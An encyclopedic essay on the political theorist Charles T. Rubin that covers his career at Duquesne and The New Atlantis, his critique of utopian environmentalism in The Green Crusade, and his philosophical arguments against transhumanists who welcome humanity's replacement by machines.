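# Charles T. Rubin: political scientist and critic of transhumanism

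## Education, academic career and The New Atlantis

Charles T. Rubin is an American political theorist and professor emeritus at Duquesne University in Pittsburgh. He first wrote about the ideas behind environmentalism. Since 2003, most of his public writing has dealt with people who hope that technology will remake the human species or create its successor. Many readers find such hopes too strange to need an answer, which Rubin says has been a difficulty in his own work on the subject. People read him mainly because he answered these hopes early and at length.

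Transhumanism is a movement to use technology to take human beings beyond their present biological limits. Proposed methods range from genetic engineering to copying a mind into a computer. The goal is to extend and enrich life, according to John Cabot University's (2025) summary of an essay by Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, a philosopher at the university and a leading advocate of the movement. A posthuman is a being descended from or made by humans that differs too much from them to count as human. Examples might include a mind that had left its body for a computer or an artificial intelligence that outlasted the people who built it.

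Rubin's disagreement with the movement is mostly about the step from the first term to the second. In Sorgner's formula, somebody is still there at the end, living longer and better, but Rubin doubts this. *Transhumanism and its Discontents*, Texas Tech University's announcement of one of his lectures, summarizes his view that transhumanism is a utopian ideology that, without its visionary rhetoric, does little more than justify human extinction.

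### Education and posts

Rubin earned a bachelor's degree in philosophy and political science from Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland in 1975 and a doctorate from Boston College in 1983. His graduate field was political theory, which studies the great political philosophers and what a community ought to aim at. He taught it first at Kenyon College in Ohio and moved to Duquesne in 1987, as Allison Keene reported in *Coupled*, a 2013 article in Duquesne's student newspaper. His later writing reflects this training, since he reads authors closely and asks where their premises lead, and does not run surveys or experiments.

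He started at Duquesne as an assistant professor and stayed for more than thirty years. Encounter Books' *Charles T. Rubin*, an author page from his time as associate professor, describes his courses as political philosophy and the "normative aspects" of policy making, meaning questions about what should be done as opposed to what would work. Late in his career, Duquesne gave him an endowed chair named for Marie-Clement Rodier. Princeton's James Madison Program announced the appointment in January 2019. Duquesne University's *Endowed Chairs, Faculty Awards and Service Highlight Annual Reception* dates the installation to 17 September without giving the year, which would be 2018 if the ceremony came before Princeton's announcement.

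The biographical notes also differ on his time at Princeton, because he held two fellowships there. The Hudson Institute's *Charles T. Rubin*, which already lists him as emeritus, records that in 2014–15 he was Garwood Visiting Professor in the Department of Politics and a visiting fellow of the James Madison Program, which studies American ideals and institutions. Tikvah's *Dr. Charles T. Rubin* records a second fellowship in the same programme in 2017–18.

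On both visits he worked on a book tentatively titled *Man Made Monstrous*. It is about classic stories of man-made monsters, such as *Frankenstein* and *The Island of Dr. Moreau*, and what people might learn from them in an age of biotechnology. Neither biography lists it among his published books. Both also mention his studies of literature and politics, which cover Henry Adams, H.G. Wells, Flannery O'Connor (written with the political scientist Leslie G. Rubin) and the novelist Neal Stephenson. Wells and Stephenson write about imagined technology, so Rubin's work on fiction overlaps considerably with his criticism of technology.

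### From ecology to robots

In the first half of his career, Rubin wrote about environmentalism and urban planning, subjects with no obvious connection to artificial intelligence. In 1989 he published a paper in the journal *Environmental Ethics* on the biologist and activist Barry Commoner and the environmental regulator William Ruckelshaus. *The Green Crusade*, his critique of popular environmental writers, followed in 1994 (some notes give 1998, the date of a later edition), and in 2000 he edited a collection on conservation and American liberal democracy.

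Rubin also worked on two smaller projects about space in those years. In early 1996 he gave a paper, "First contact: Copernican moment or nine day's wonder?", at a conference in San Jose on the search for optical signals from extraterrestrial intelligence. The title refers to two possibilities, that contact would change humanity's view of its own place, as Copernicus did, or that people would soon lose interest. The other project was on the policy problem of asteroids that might strike the Earth.

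Rubin's review *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, published in The New Atlantis in summer 2023, offers one clue to his change of subject. He recalls that he had briefly compared two imagined futures in *The Green Crusade* (1994). One was the world of robots that some technologists foresaw. The other came from deep ecology, a movement of the 1970s and 1980s that denied human beings any special rank in nature; one of its writers had speculated about Sasquatch, the legendary ape-man, as a more mature kind of human. Rubin had called the pair "two sides of the same coin" because neither future had a place for people as they are.

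The rest is inference. Rubin had been asking what happens to politics when reformers find fault with the human condition itself. Most likely he kept that question and turned to new examples because, around 2000, the boldest answers came from people who wrote about machines. His work on aliens and asteroids fits this reading, since it had accustomed him to treating the survival and standing of the whole species as a matter for political science. He returns to asteroids in the 2023 review, remarking that an Earth without people would still suffer the next major impact, which people might have averted.

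### The New Atlantis

Rubin published his work on the new subject in *The New Atlantis*, a magazine that Eric Cohen and Adam Keiper founded in Washington in 2003 at the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a socially conservative advocacy group. The name comes from Francis Bacon's unfinished utopia about an island guided by a college of scientists. An editorial in the first issue promised to steer between "euphoria and despair" about new technology. By 2014, according to its masthead, the Center for the Study of Technology and Society was publishing the magazine in partnership with the original group. Ari Schulman has since succeeded Keiper as editor.

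The first issue of The New Atlantis, published in spring 2003, carried eight essays. Rubin's essay, "Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature", was the only one about thinking machines, and the editors described it as being about "the project to make human beings extinct". Most of the other contributors wrote about biology and medicine. Leon Kass, then chairman of the President's Council on Bioethics, wrote on biotechnology and the pursuit of perfection, and Yuval Levin and Gilbert Meilaender wrote on bioethics.

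In the second issue, Larry Arnhart argued that biotechnology will not change human bodies, brains and desires. If he was right, much of the general alarm about redesigned people was unfounded. His argument has less force against Rubin than against Rubin's colleagues, because a machine could displace human beings without altering human nature.

Rubin became a regular contributor to The New Atlantis. In winter 2004 he wrote on "superior performance" for a set of essays on biotechnology and the good life. In 2005 he wrote about the 1920s debate between the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who welcomed a science that overturns every inherited limit, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who feared what governments would do with it. In 2006 he reviewed four books on transhumanism and then Daniel Dennett's theory of religion. By 2011 the magazine's masthead listed him as a contributing editor. Its imprint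 at Encounter Books published his *Eclipse of Man*, on human extinction and the idea of progress, in 2014.

Rubin also published elsewhere. In 2008 the President's Council on Bioethics included two commissioned pieces by him in its volume on human dignity, one of them a reply to Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher and then one of the best-known transhumanists. The same year he contributed a chapter, "What is the Good of Transhumanism?", to an academic collection on medical enhancement, and in 2016 he made his case in an opinion piece for *The Washington Post*. But *The New Atlantis* remained his main outlet, and its character affects how far readers can rely on what he published there.

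Editors, not scientific referees, review articles in The New Atlantis. This became a public issue in 2016, when the magazine ran a 143-page survey of research on sexuality and gender co-written by the psychiatrist Paul McHugh. Faculty members at Johns Hopkins University objected that it misdescribed the state of the science, and more than 600 people connected with the medical school signed a petition asking the institution to disavow it. The survey was unrelated to Rubin's subject, but the dispute shows that the editorial process leaves readers to judge scientific claims for themselves. The lack of referees matters little for Rubin's arguments about what people ought to want, but it matters more for those that depend on what machines can or cannot do.

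The New Atlantis has generally favoured nuclear power, genetically modified food and crewed missions to Mars, and has sometimes printed libertarian defences of human enhancement. Its contributors mostly object to using technology to redesign human beings. In response, the Extropy Institute, an early transhumanist organisation, called the magazine a rallying point for "neo-Luddites", and the designer Natasha Vita-More described it as a ring of "bioconservatives", a common label for people who oppose altering human biology. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin found the wider conservative movement in bioethics "mean-spirited, mystical, and emotional". Jonathan Moreno, a liberal bioethicist, thought the magazine's vision very dark but granted that it was right to worry about the ends of science as well as the means.

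The magazine's tone on machine intelligence has changed over time. The winter 2006 issue included Rubin's review of the transhumanists and an essay by Mark Halpern on the fallacy of thinking computers. The summer 2023 issue, which included Rubin's latest review, opened with a set of articles on AI in which Schulman explained why readers should believe the hype this time.

The magazine also had a blog, Futurisms, which covered human enhancement, artificial intelligence and the future of humanity, the subjects in which Rubin specialized. Rubin wrote for it alongside the magazine's editors. When *Eclipse of Man* came out, The New Atlantis announced it there, and the editors declared that no one had written "more intelligently and perceptively" about the moral and political side of these questions. They were his colleagues and publishers, and the post told readers how to buy the book, so the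 praise is weak evidence of quality. It is better evidence of his standing at the magazine, since the editors traced their own coverage of these questions back to his essay in the first issue.

### Space

Rubin criticises transhumanism, but his essays on space show that he does not oppose all large technical ambitions. He published "Thumos in Space" in 2007 (*thumos* is the Greek word for spiritedness, the part of the soul that seeks honour and takes risks). The New Atlantis has published two more of his essays on space since 2020. In the first, "The Case Against the Case Against Space" (spring 2021), he argued that if people had to solve the human condition before trying anything new, they would never do so.

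The second, "Middle Seat to the Moon", appeared in The New Atlantis in fall 2022 and is the fuller statement. Rubin starts from a scene in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001* in which the only passenger on a shuttle sleeps through a spectacular approach to a space station. He argues that spaceflight has to become routine to grow, but that routine destroys the wonder on which public support depends. President Nixon promoted the space shuttle as a way of "routinizing" travel into near space, and the public then lost interest.

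Rubin then considers what the billionaires who build rockets offer in place of wonder. Richard Branson sells the view for $450,000 a ticket. Jeff Bezos imagines a trillion people living in space colonies, with the Earth zoned for homes and light industry. Rubin traces this plan to the physicist J. D. Bernal's 1929 speculations. He calculates that if a billion people stayed on the planet, the Earth would belong to a tenth of one per cent of humanity. Elon Musk wants a settlement on Mars as insurance against extinction. Rubin would bet on Musk to get there first, but he thinks both visions are too distant to move ordinary people.

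Rubin draws his own remedy from sport and music. A baseball game follows fixed rules, and a concert audience may know every piece, yet people still go because they admire excellence. Astronauts who practise routine tasks to the point of excellence could hold the public's interest in the same way, provided that space agencies stop hiding the danger. The virtues required include courage, humility and resourcefulness, a list Rubin takes partly from Ernest Shackleton's account of Antarctic exploration. He calls them republican virtues, open to anyone who works hard enough.

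Rubin's own evidence counts against part of this. The Apollo programme had many heroes, but he concedes that the public and politicians were losing interest before it ended. He also grants that the Hubble and Webb telescopes, which carry no astronauts, have captured public attention. He can reply that NASA wasted its best stories by playing down the risks. That may be true, but he doesn't test it. The essay is more persuasive as a guide to what he values. He accepts danger, expense and the settlement of other planets as long as the people involved remain recognisably human, and he ends by noting that some of the billionaires seem unsure whether they want a human future.

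### Recent work

"Humanity Does Not Strike Back", published in summer 2023, addresses that doubt in a review of a book by the critic Adam Kirsch. Kirsch describes how radical environmentalists and transhumanists have come to agree that humanity should make way for something else. Rubin thinks Kirsch describes this fairly but responds to it feebly. Kirsch sees that the prospect is terrible but cannot find solid ground for rejecting it, and he ends by hoping that "we" will not belong to the last generation. Rubin calls this irresponsible in the sense used by the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that people living now have a duty to see that humanity continues.

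This is the latest essay under his name in the magazine's contents up to winter 2024. The next two issues contain nothing by him, which is not unusual, since five issues separated his 2021 and 2022 essays. He has also led an online seminar on transhumanism and death. The *Witherspoon Forum*, a programme of the Witherspoon Institute, a research centre in Princeton, lists the seminar but gives no year.

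## The Green Crusade and the critique of utopian environmentalism

In *The Green Crusade* (1994), Rubin tries to explain why Americans stopped seeing factory smoke as a sign of progress. Alexander Volokh's review in Reason, *How Green Is Our Valley?* (1995), quotes a 1915 Congregational hymn in which the cities "their smokey banners fling". By the 1990s the same smoke stood for corporate irresponsibility. According to the publisher's description, Rubin thinks it is too simple to say that pollution got worse and people noticed. Dirty air and vanishing habitats almost certainly existed earlier, but people defined them in other terms, which implied other remedies. A small group of popular writers supplied the new terms, and a political programme came with them.

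Rubin calls these writers utopian reformers. Utopian reform, in this sense, aims to remake the human condition as a whole, not only to correct particular harms. A plan to reorganise work, family life and education so that humanity fits into nature is utopian, whereas a limit on sulphur from power stations is ordinary reform. Rubin thought utopian plans would end in totalitarian government, and that a "green" totalitarianism might replace the "red" kind as it declined.

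### The case against Rachel Carson

Rubin's first subject is Rachel Carson, the biologist whose *Silent Spring* (1962) warned that pesticides were poisoning wildlife and people. He restated his case against her for the book's fiftieth anniversary in *Reading Rachel Carson* (The New Atlantis, 2012). He separates a "low road" in her argument, the fear of poison, from a "high road", a new moral view of nature, and thinks both fail for different reasons.

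On the low road, Rubin compared some of Carson's claims about human health with the sources she cited. In one claim about DDT, then the best-known insecticide, she wrote that medical reports of low sperm production among crop-dusting pilots gave "some indication of the possible effect on human beings". Her source was a 1949 letter to the *Journal of the American Medical Association* from a Phoenix doctor who had seen the condition in three crop dusters and asked whether DDT or its solvent, xylene, might be the cause. The journal's expert replied that neither chemical had any known specific effect of this kind and suggested looking into carbon monoxide or a pituitary fault, but added that clinical data were scarce and a proper study would be valuable. Carson's word "possible" was therefore literally defensible, but her sentence did not reveal that the source described only three cases or that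 the expert had suggested looking into other causes.

The second example is worse for Carson. American investigators had given prisoner volunteers fairly low doses of DDT over a long period. Carson reported that the investigators had dismissed their volunteers' complaint of headache and "pain in every bone" as psychoneurotic. The complaint came from one man, who had taken 138 doses in 155 days. A full examination found nothing wrong, and he did not seem to take his symptoms seriously. The investigators concluded that no volunteer had shown any illness attributable to DDT. Carson was free to dispute this conclusion, as Rubin says, but she never mentioned it.

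In two further cases Carson quoted or cited a source correctly but left out important context. The virologist Macfarlane Burnet had argued that a peak of leukaemia at three to four years of age pointed to some cause of mutation around birth. Carson placed his words between passages on an insecticide solvent and a relative of certain herbicides. The possible causes Burnet suggested, all speculative, included coffee, cigarettes, drugs taken in pregnancy and infant formula. He did not mention pesticides, and he doubted that any pervasive pollutant was responsible, because the increase did not appear among Black Americans. Carson also cited an Australian study of 16 people who had become mentally ill after long exposure to organophosphate insecticides. She did not mention that its author had run no statistical test, or that only three of 16 physicians in fruit-growing districts had noticed any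 rise in mental illness.

Carson's defenders have answered criticism of her accuracy in several ways. In 1987 the Rachel Carson Council, which continues her work, said that nobody had yet shown it a valid example of an error. Rubin's examples refute that defence. The ecologist Lamont Cole, reviewing *Silent Spring* for *Scientific American* in 1962, conceded that Carson had selected evidence in a partisan way but thought this justified because professional publicists had already persuaded the public of the opposite view. Cole was defending the book as advocacy and giving up the claim that she reported the science impartially. The historian of science Daniel Kevles argued in *The New York Review of Books* in October 1994 that the errors do not overturn her main conclusion. He pointed out that a panel of President Kennedy's Science Advisory Committee had endorsed her main findings in 1963 and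 had agreed in particular that manufacturers should have to show a pesticide to be safe before anyone used it.

The third answer is the best, though it does not excuse the prisoner passage. Rubin shows that Carson misused several sources, but not how often she did so, because he examined only a few and says that a full check was beyond his scope. He nevertheless concludes that the lapses form a pattern, which a handful of cases picked by a critic cannot establish for a whole book. The Publishers Weekly reviewer of *The Green Crusade* (1994) took him to be charging her with deliberate misrepresentation. Rubin's own science is also dated. In 2012 he still thought it very unlikely that DDT causes cancer; three years later the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans.

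In *How to make a villain*, historian David Hecht argues that Carson's first opponents were defending their idea of science, while those of the early twenty-first century were mostly defending free markets. His account may explain who repeats Rubin's examples, but it has no bearing on whether Carson quoted the prisoner study fairly.

One of Rubin's complaints is that Carson had no settled idea of nature. She compared humanity to a man on the edge of a cliff, to the start of an avalanche and to a pebble dropped in a pond. These images imply different theories, because a fall from a cliff is final, an avalanche grows, and ripples fade as they spread. Rubin's best example is roadside spraying. Carson opposed wholesale spraying because it killed the wildflowers, but accepted selective spraying of trees and large woody plants. Many of those flowers came from Europe, grow best on disturbed ground,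 and would lose out to the woody plants if people left the verge alone. She was defending a piece of nature that people had made by importing the flowers, building the road and cutting back the woody plants. Rubin infers that she could not say which interventions in nature are legitimate, and on this point he seems to be right. Cole, who liked her book, also thought that ecologists had already abandoned her "balance of nature".

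### From warnings to programmes

"The Green Crusade," a favourable 1994 review in *First Things*, describes Carson as the last major environmentalist who offered no plan for society. In Rubin's account, the writers after her did offer one.

Barry Commoner, who ran for president in 1980, blamed pollution on the pursuit of profit. In *The Poverty of Power* (1976), he proposed central control of production in the name of energy efficiency. He knew that planners can become tyrants, so he also proposed making everything more democratic as a safeguard. Rubin doubts that comprehensive planning and democracy can be combined so easily.

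Paul Ehrlich, author of *The Population Bomb*, blamed environmental problems on population growth. He expected famine, plague and war, and proposed a federal Department of Population and Environment, which, as Volokh recounts, would have kept television programmes about large families off the air. Ehrlich called his birth-control programmes voluntary, but he admired China's population policy, and he and Anne Ehrlich openly discussed sterilisation policy for poor countries. The ecologist Garrett Hardin went further, imagining a world of separate and somewhat hostile tribes, with eugenic policies run by an administrative body. He asked who would guard the guardians but did not answer.

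*The Limits to Growth* (1972), a study for the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with the planet's future, used computer models to warn that population and resource use could not keep rising. The Club's second volume, two years later, called for extensive regional planning in which each sector of the economy would serve the whole. Rubin calls this planning totalitarian and describes the first volume as part of a publicity campaign. He also criticises the economist E. F. Schumacher, although *Small Is Beautiful* (1973) favoured small communities and simple "intermediate" technology. Schumacher wanted traditional wisdom to settle both the goals of life and the means. Rubin objects that this leaves no room, even in small communities, for people who want to live otherwise.

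The last group is the deep ecologists, among them the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess. Some hoped to recover the life of hunter-gatherers in small, isolated communities. Rubin points out that they also wanted to keep artificial food production, the professions and the arts, and that small communities would need an outside power to keep the peace between them. In his reading, their plans depended on the civilisation they wanted to dismantle.

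### Testing the argument

Put in order, Rubin's argument has three steps:

1. Popular writers turned many separate harms into a single "environmental" problem.
2. The environment includes everything, so a problem with the environment seems to demand a change in everything.
3. Nobody can change everything without the power to override people who disagree.

Most of the favourable reviews came from conservative or libertarian magazines, whose readers already distrusted regulation. Kevles, the reviewer closest to being a specialist, found the book "searching and provocative" but disputed much of it. He also gave the author's name as Richard Rubin. A bookseller's page for *The Green Crusade* quotes only "searching and provocative" from his review, although the book accuses Carson of dropping context.

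The first step is partly true. Rubin supports it by noting that Carson did no original research for *Silent Spring*; she collected other people's findings, after which the public began to see one problem where scientists had studied many. But a problem that writers have framed can still be real, and an older way of describing it can hide the harm. Kevles tells of Alice Hamilton, a physician who investigated industrial poisons and campaigned in the 1920s against lead in petrol. A pharmacist in Salt Lake City told her that he knew of no lead poisoning near the smelters. When she expressed disbelief, he explained that he had thought she meant "white men"; there was plenty among immigrants.

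Hamilton's work also weakens the claim that a few bestselling authors started environmentalism. In *The Myth of Silent Spring*, the historian Chad Montrie finds environmental protest in the nineteenth century and traces later campaigns to labour unions, sportsmen's clubs and community groups. People with no theory of "the environment" objected to what was in their own air and water. Rubin can still argue that Carson and her successors joined these complaints together, but not that they invented them. He grants that careless use of pesticides can be extremely dangerous.

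Rubin states the second step most clearly in an essay for the Ashbrook Center in Ohio, *Environmentalism, Constitutionalism, and the Public Good* (1996). He argues that if everything is connected to everything else, leaving decisions to local bodies makes no sense, since only central planners could follow all the consequences. He adds that no planner is competent to do so. This explains how some of the writers he discusses reasoned, but it describes what governments did much less well. The official response to *Silent Spring*, ten years later, was a ban on most American uses of one chemical, DDT. Kevles describes environmental policy since the 1960s as a bargain in which industry may use air, water and soil if it does not greatly abuse them. Rubin's essay even contains evidence against his own inference, because he praises a book by Michael Greve, who argued that the Supreme Court had rejected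 the idea of environmental regulation without a stopping point. By then, writers had been claiming for thirty years that everything is connected, and ordinary institutions had limited the effect of that claim on policy.

The strength of the third step depends heavily on the author. It is hard to dispute for Ehrlich and Hardin, who named the coercive measures themselves. The reviewer for First Things thought the charge was stretched when applied to the Club of Rome, since *The Limits to Growth* never described the institutions that would carry out its plan. Kevles granted that some proposals could greatly enlarge government power, but thought that the more they threatened to do so, the less likely anyone was to adopt them. He also noted that Rubin had missed some radicals, such as those in Earth First!, who were drawn to anarchy rather than government control.

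Volokh defends the conclusion by arguing that any movement that treats one principle as the highest good will be totalitarian: "How could they not be?" That may hold for a single author with a single principle, but the authors Rubin criticises did not share one. Commoner blamed profit, Ehrlich blamed births, the Club of Rome blamed growth, and the deep ecologists blamed the belief that people matter more than other creatures. A government could not have carried out all these programmes together, and most people who called themselves environmentalists had not committed to any of them. Although Rubin makes a strong case against several books, his case against the wider movement is much weaker.

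### What Rubin proposed instead

Rubin also criticised writers on his own side. He faulted the journalists Ronald Bailey and Michael Fumento, who specialised in debunking environmental scares, for never making clear what they supported. He had made much the same complaint about Carson, so it is reasonable to ask what he himself supported.

Before *The Green Crusade*, Rubin wrote a 1989 article in *Environmental Ethics* that paired Commoner with William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who banned DDT in 1972. Commoner wanted to change the economic system, while Ruckelshaus had to make decisions about particular substances under particular laws. The pairing suggests that Rubin was already interested in the gap between comprehensive theories and the daily work of regulation.

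According to Volokh's summary, *The Green Crusade* ends by advising popular writers to respect scientific method. It also recommends that people name individual problems instead of talking about "the environment", and that they prefer small, local solutions to global schemes. These last two recommendations can conflict, because a precisely named problem may be global. The *First Things* reviewer gives carbon dioxide levels as an example of a properly named problem, and no town can control those by itself.

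Rubin came close to admitting this in 1996. Some critics of environmentalism wanted to treat it as a religion, which the state should tolerate but not fund, and Greve hoped to leave as much as possible to property rights and private agreement. Rubin rejected both as ways of avoiding the argument. He wrote that clean air, global warming and the ozone layer raise real questions of the public good, and that citizens have to debate these questions and the moral ideas behind them in public. Giving up on that debate would be "one more nail in the coffin" of American self-government. His position is quite different from the free-market one that Hecht finds in Carson's later critics.

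Rubin looked for a better model in the years before Carson. He edited *Conservation Reconsidered* (2000), a collection on John Muir, Theodore Roosevelt, Gifford Pinchot and Aldo Leopold. Its contributors argue that scholars have misread these early conservationists by interpreting them in terms of present-day disputes. A sympathetic reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books, a conservative quarterly, wrote that Roosevelt and his contemporaries, unlike modern environmentalists, saw man as part of nature and wanted to preserve wilderness partly because it formed the character of citizens. The reviewer conceded, however, that their "scientific management" helped to build the administrative state.

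Civic environmentalism, an idea often linked with Rubin, means giving local people real authority over the resources they use. It is meant to keep the conservationists' concern for citizenship without the central planning. Rubin did not coin the phrase, nor does he use it in the 1996 essay. His connection with it comes through the political scientist Marc Landy, a contributor to *Conservation Reconsidered*. *Civic Environmentalism*, a handout by the educational group Learning to Give, cites a 2001 work by Landy and Rubin for the view that such efforts need support from local, state and federal government. The year before, Rubin had responded to Landy's talk on the idea's place in the American political tradition, at a conference recorded in the Marshall Institute's *Decentralization of Environmental Policymaking* (2000).

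Other speakers at that conference gave evidence for the idea and described its limits. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom reported many cases in which local users had sustained a shared resource with their own rules. In Nepal, a farmer who shirked work on the irrigation system could lose his cow to a neighbourhood "cow jail", where the others took the milk until he paid up. Ostrom added that people organise in this way only when they can see the problem, trust one another and expect to gain, and that small institutions can become local tyrannies. DeWitt John, who had studied 17 cases of watershed management with colleagues, found that collaboration often improved water quality but that it took regulation to get local people to take part. *The Limits of Civic Environmentalism* (2000), a study based on cases and interviews, adds that moving decisions from Washington to states and localities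 may not give citizens a larger part in them.

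## Human extinction as a goal: the argument against transhumanism

Rubin began his criticism of transhumanism with *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, his 2003 essay in The New Atlantis. It is about a small group of writers on robotics and computing whom he calls extinctionists because they predict that machines will replace humanity and welcome that outcome. Rubin found it more remarkable that they welcomed human extinction than that they predicted it.

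Rubin names four of them. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote *Mind Children* (1988), on how machines might inherit the world from people. Ray Kurzweil, who invented the first text-to-speech reading systems for the blind, expects people to merge with their computers. Gregory Paul, an evolutionary biologist, and Earl Cox, an expert in artificial intelligence, wrote *Beyond Humanity*, which sums up the human problem as "First we suffer, then we die." Rubin takes them seriously. NASA and the US military had paid for some of Moravec's research, and Kurzweil held the National Medal of Technology.

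The extinctionists reason that the brain is a machine that obeys the laws of physics, so engineers can in principle duplicate whatever it does. They expect computers to match and then surpass it, scanners to map individual brains synapse by synapse, and people to move their minds into machines that do not age. In their view, anyone who stays behind will lose the evolutionary competition, though a few may survive in something like a zoo.

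Rubin sets feasibility aside and asks whether the result would be worth having. He finds nearly every part of the transhumanist story doubtful, but he thinks a critic who relies on impossibility is betting on the limits of human ingenuity, which nobody can know in advance. He also saw that armies, hospitals and businesses would pay for much of the technology for their own reasons. New inventions cannot easily refute his argument, but it has to succeed as philosophy alone.

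Rubin argues that people who moved into machines would not survive to enjoy the result, and that what appeals to human beings need not be good for the beings that replaced them. He also argues that humanity has no evolutionary duty to let such beings replace it.

### Moving a mind into a machine

Moravec's promise of immortality depends on pattern identity, the view that a person is a pattern of mental processes, which survives if it is copied into a machine. "The rest is jelly," he writes. He argues that the body is not what matters, because it changes greatly over a lifetime while the person remains. Rubin answers that changes in the body do change the person. People of 45 have different longings and duties from those they had at 16, partly because they have aged. A mind in a machine would change far more, since it would think much faster, forget nothing and perceive the world through different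 senses. The closest comparison Rubin can find is between an adult and the baby he once was, a link so weak that Rubin has only other people's word that an old photograph of a baby shows him.

This comparison weakens his argument. Nobody thinks a baby has died when it has grown into an adult. If a machine were related to a person as closely as an adult is to a baby, Moravec could reasonably call that survival. A transfer might also be gradual, as growing up is. If surgeons replaced a patient's brain cells one at a time with artificial parts that did the same work, an observer could never say that the patient had just died.

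Rubin's best reply uses Moravec's own concession that immortals would have to continually discard parts of themselves to keep up with their competitors. They must "die bit by bit" until outside pressures have completely remade them and their old memories are archived. Moravec even describes the main benefit of mind transplants as a temporary comfort to human sentiment. By his own account, gradual replacement spreads out the loss of the person but does not prevent it. Rubin asks whom Moravec means by "we", a question that is hard to answer well.

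A transhumanist can also stop insisting that personal identity be preserved. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is the continuity of memory, character and intention, which comes in degrees, rather than strict identity. Nick Bostrom similarly wrote that preserving personal identity "is not everything", a remark Rubin quotes in *What is the Good of Transhumanism?* (2008). Rubin also asks there which of several copies of an uploaded mind would be the original person, a question Bostrom admitted was difficult. To Rubin, the difficulty suggests that the self would no longer mean what it means now, but Parfit's followers would take it as evidence that identity was never the important thing.

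Parfit's view makes a modest transfer look acceptable, because most of the person's memories and character would carry over. It offers much less support for the distant future Moravec describes, in which almost none of them would remain. Rubin's claim is therefore a strong objection to the immortality that makes uploading attractive, though a weak one to the first upload.

### Goods for other beings

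Rubin next asks whether a large-eyed lemur, a distant ancestor of human beings, could have imagined a good human life. It would feel only fear and confusion in the modern world, and he thinks people would react the same way to a world of machines. The extinctionists describe that world in terms that please human readers. Moravec, for example, imagines that its inhabitants will bring back the dead. But they would need love or curiosity to want to do so, human traits that redesigned minds might not keep. Rubin adapts Arthur C. Clarke's remark about technology and magic to suggest that sufficiently advanced benevolence may be indistinguishable from malevolence, an idea he had already used in his 1996 paper on contact with extraterrestrials.

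The lemur example shows that the value of a posthuman world is unknown, not that it is bad. Most people think it is good that human beings evolved, however frightened the lemur would be. Rubin goes too far when he calls the extinctionist vision a "dangerous delusion" partly on these grounds. But he can fairly say that its advocates have given no reason to accept it. They propose to replace everyone, probably permanently, and a benefit that nobody can describe is a poor reason to do that.

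*What is the Good of Transhumanism?* extends the argument from the extinctionists to the wider movement. Transhumanists start with health, wealth, happiness and long life, which nearly everyone wants. They then promise beings so different from us that the words for these goods may no longer mean the same things. Rubin's clearest example is David Pearce, a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association, who wants to re-engineer brains for constant happiness. Pearce thinks people have a duty to end suffering in every creature, on other planets if necessary. Rubin asks readers to imagine a fleet arriving at Earth on such a mission, which would probably cause alarm.

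Other transhumanists avoid Pearce's single goal and would let each person become whatever they like or stay as they are. Rubin doubts that the choice to stay human would last. *The Transhumanist FAQ*, which Bostrom wrote, holds that parents have a moral responsibility to use safe genetic methods for their children's health, though it would leave most such decisions to conscience. Refusing a child a necessary blood transfusion can already count as neglect. Rubin argues that once most children had enhancements, refusing those could count as neglect too.

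The FAQ also offers reassurance about how posthumans would treat everyone else, noting that the tallest 90 per cent of the population could kill or enslave the shortest tenth but do not. Rubin finds the example bizarre. It leaves out how people have treated animals and how technologically stronger societies have treated weaker ones, and some parents already give their short children growth hormone. These arguments about pressure are among his best because they depend on how people behave now and require no theory of posthuman minds.

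In the same collection, Bostrom (2008) defended the opposite view, arguing that some posthuman ways of living would be very worthwhile and that becoming posthuman could be very good for human beings. Elsewhere he suggested exploring posthuman values in small steps. This answers the lemur example well, because people who move slowly can judge each stage before trying the next. Rubin expects competition to push them on whatever they decide, though neither he nor Bostrom can show how strong that pressure would be. Vaccari (2019) was later even less favourable to Bostrom, concluding in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* that posthumanity is an unintelligible concept with no moral force, but still thought the debate about particular enhancements worth having.

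### Evolution and the duty to make way

The extinctionists also present the replacement of humanity as the next stage of evolution. They argue that since humans can now direct evolution, they should use that ability to produce something better. Rubin replies in the 2003 essay that nothing in evolutionary theory obliges a species to commit suicide, and that the prospect of losing a struggle with machines is no reason to give up before it starts. He recalls Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon*, whose inhabitants destroy most of their machines to avoid being overtaken. He also questions Moravec's expectation that machines will treat humans as parents, because "prey" would be a likelier word for a defeated competitor.

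Rubin is right that predicting who will survive does not settle who ought to survive. But many transhumanists can accept this without changing their other views. Bostrom would favour posthumans if their lives were more worthwhile than human lives, and Pearce wants to redesign nature because suffering is bad. Neither reason depends on a duty to evolution, so Rubin has to answer both with his other arguments.

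### Finitude as an answer

In 2003 Rubin wanted to improve people's understanding of human life, so that they would be harder to persuade that machines were "just like us" or better. He thought it unpromising to limit the power of computers, because people already relied on them so heavily and he saw no natural stopping point. His central idea is finitude, meaning the limits of human life, above all ageing, death and dependence on a body. He holds that love, courage and charity are inseparable from these limits. He retells a Jewish story about a pious carter who dies and is granted his heartfelt wish to go on being a carter in the World to Come.

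Courage is his strongest case, since a being that nothing could harm would have no use for it. But this supports having some limits without showing that the present ones are right. People who lived for 300 years would still have much to lose. One reader, commenting on John Messerly's 2016 summary of the essay for a transhumanist website, called Rubin "a bit Panglossian", since praising the human condition is easier in a rich country than in poverty or sickness. This is partly unfair, because Rubin wants technology to relieve real hardship. But he gives no rule for where relief ends and the rejection of finitude begins. Better education also seems a weak defence against the military and commercial incentives he describes.

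### Rubin and Bostrom on dignity

Rubin and Bostrom each wrote an essay for the President's Council's 2008 volume, *Human Dignity and Bioethics*, and Rubin also wrote a reply to Bostrom's. In "Human Dignity and the Future of Man", which The New Atlantis has republished, Rubin argues that transhumanists find dignity in the refusal to accept limits. If people deserve respect only for trying to become something else, what they are now deserves little. He calls this attitude "cattle-prod humanitarianism". He adds that transhumanists praise free choice while describing the brain as a machine, which makes it hard to say who is choosing. This second criticism is weaker. Rubin admits in a note that the problem is not unique to transhumanism, and many philosophers think a choice can be free even if it has physical causes.

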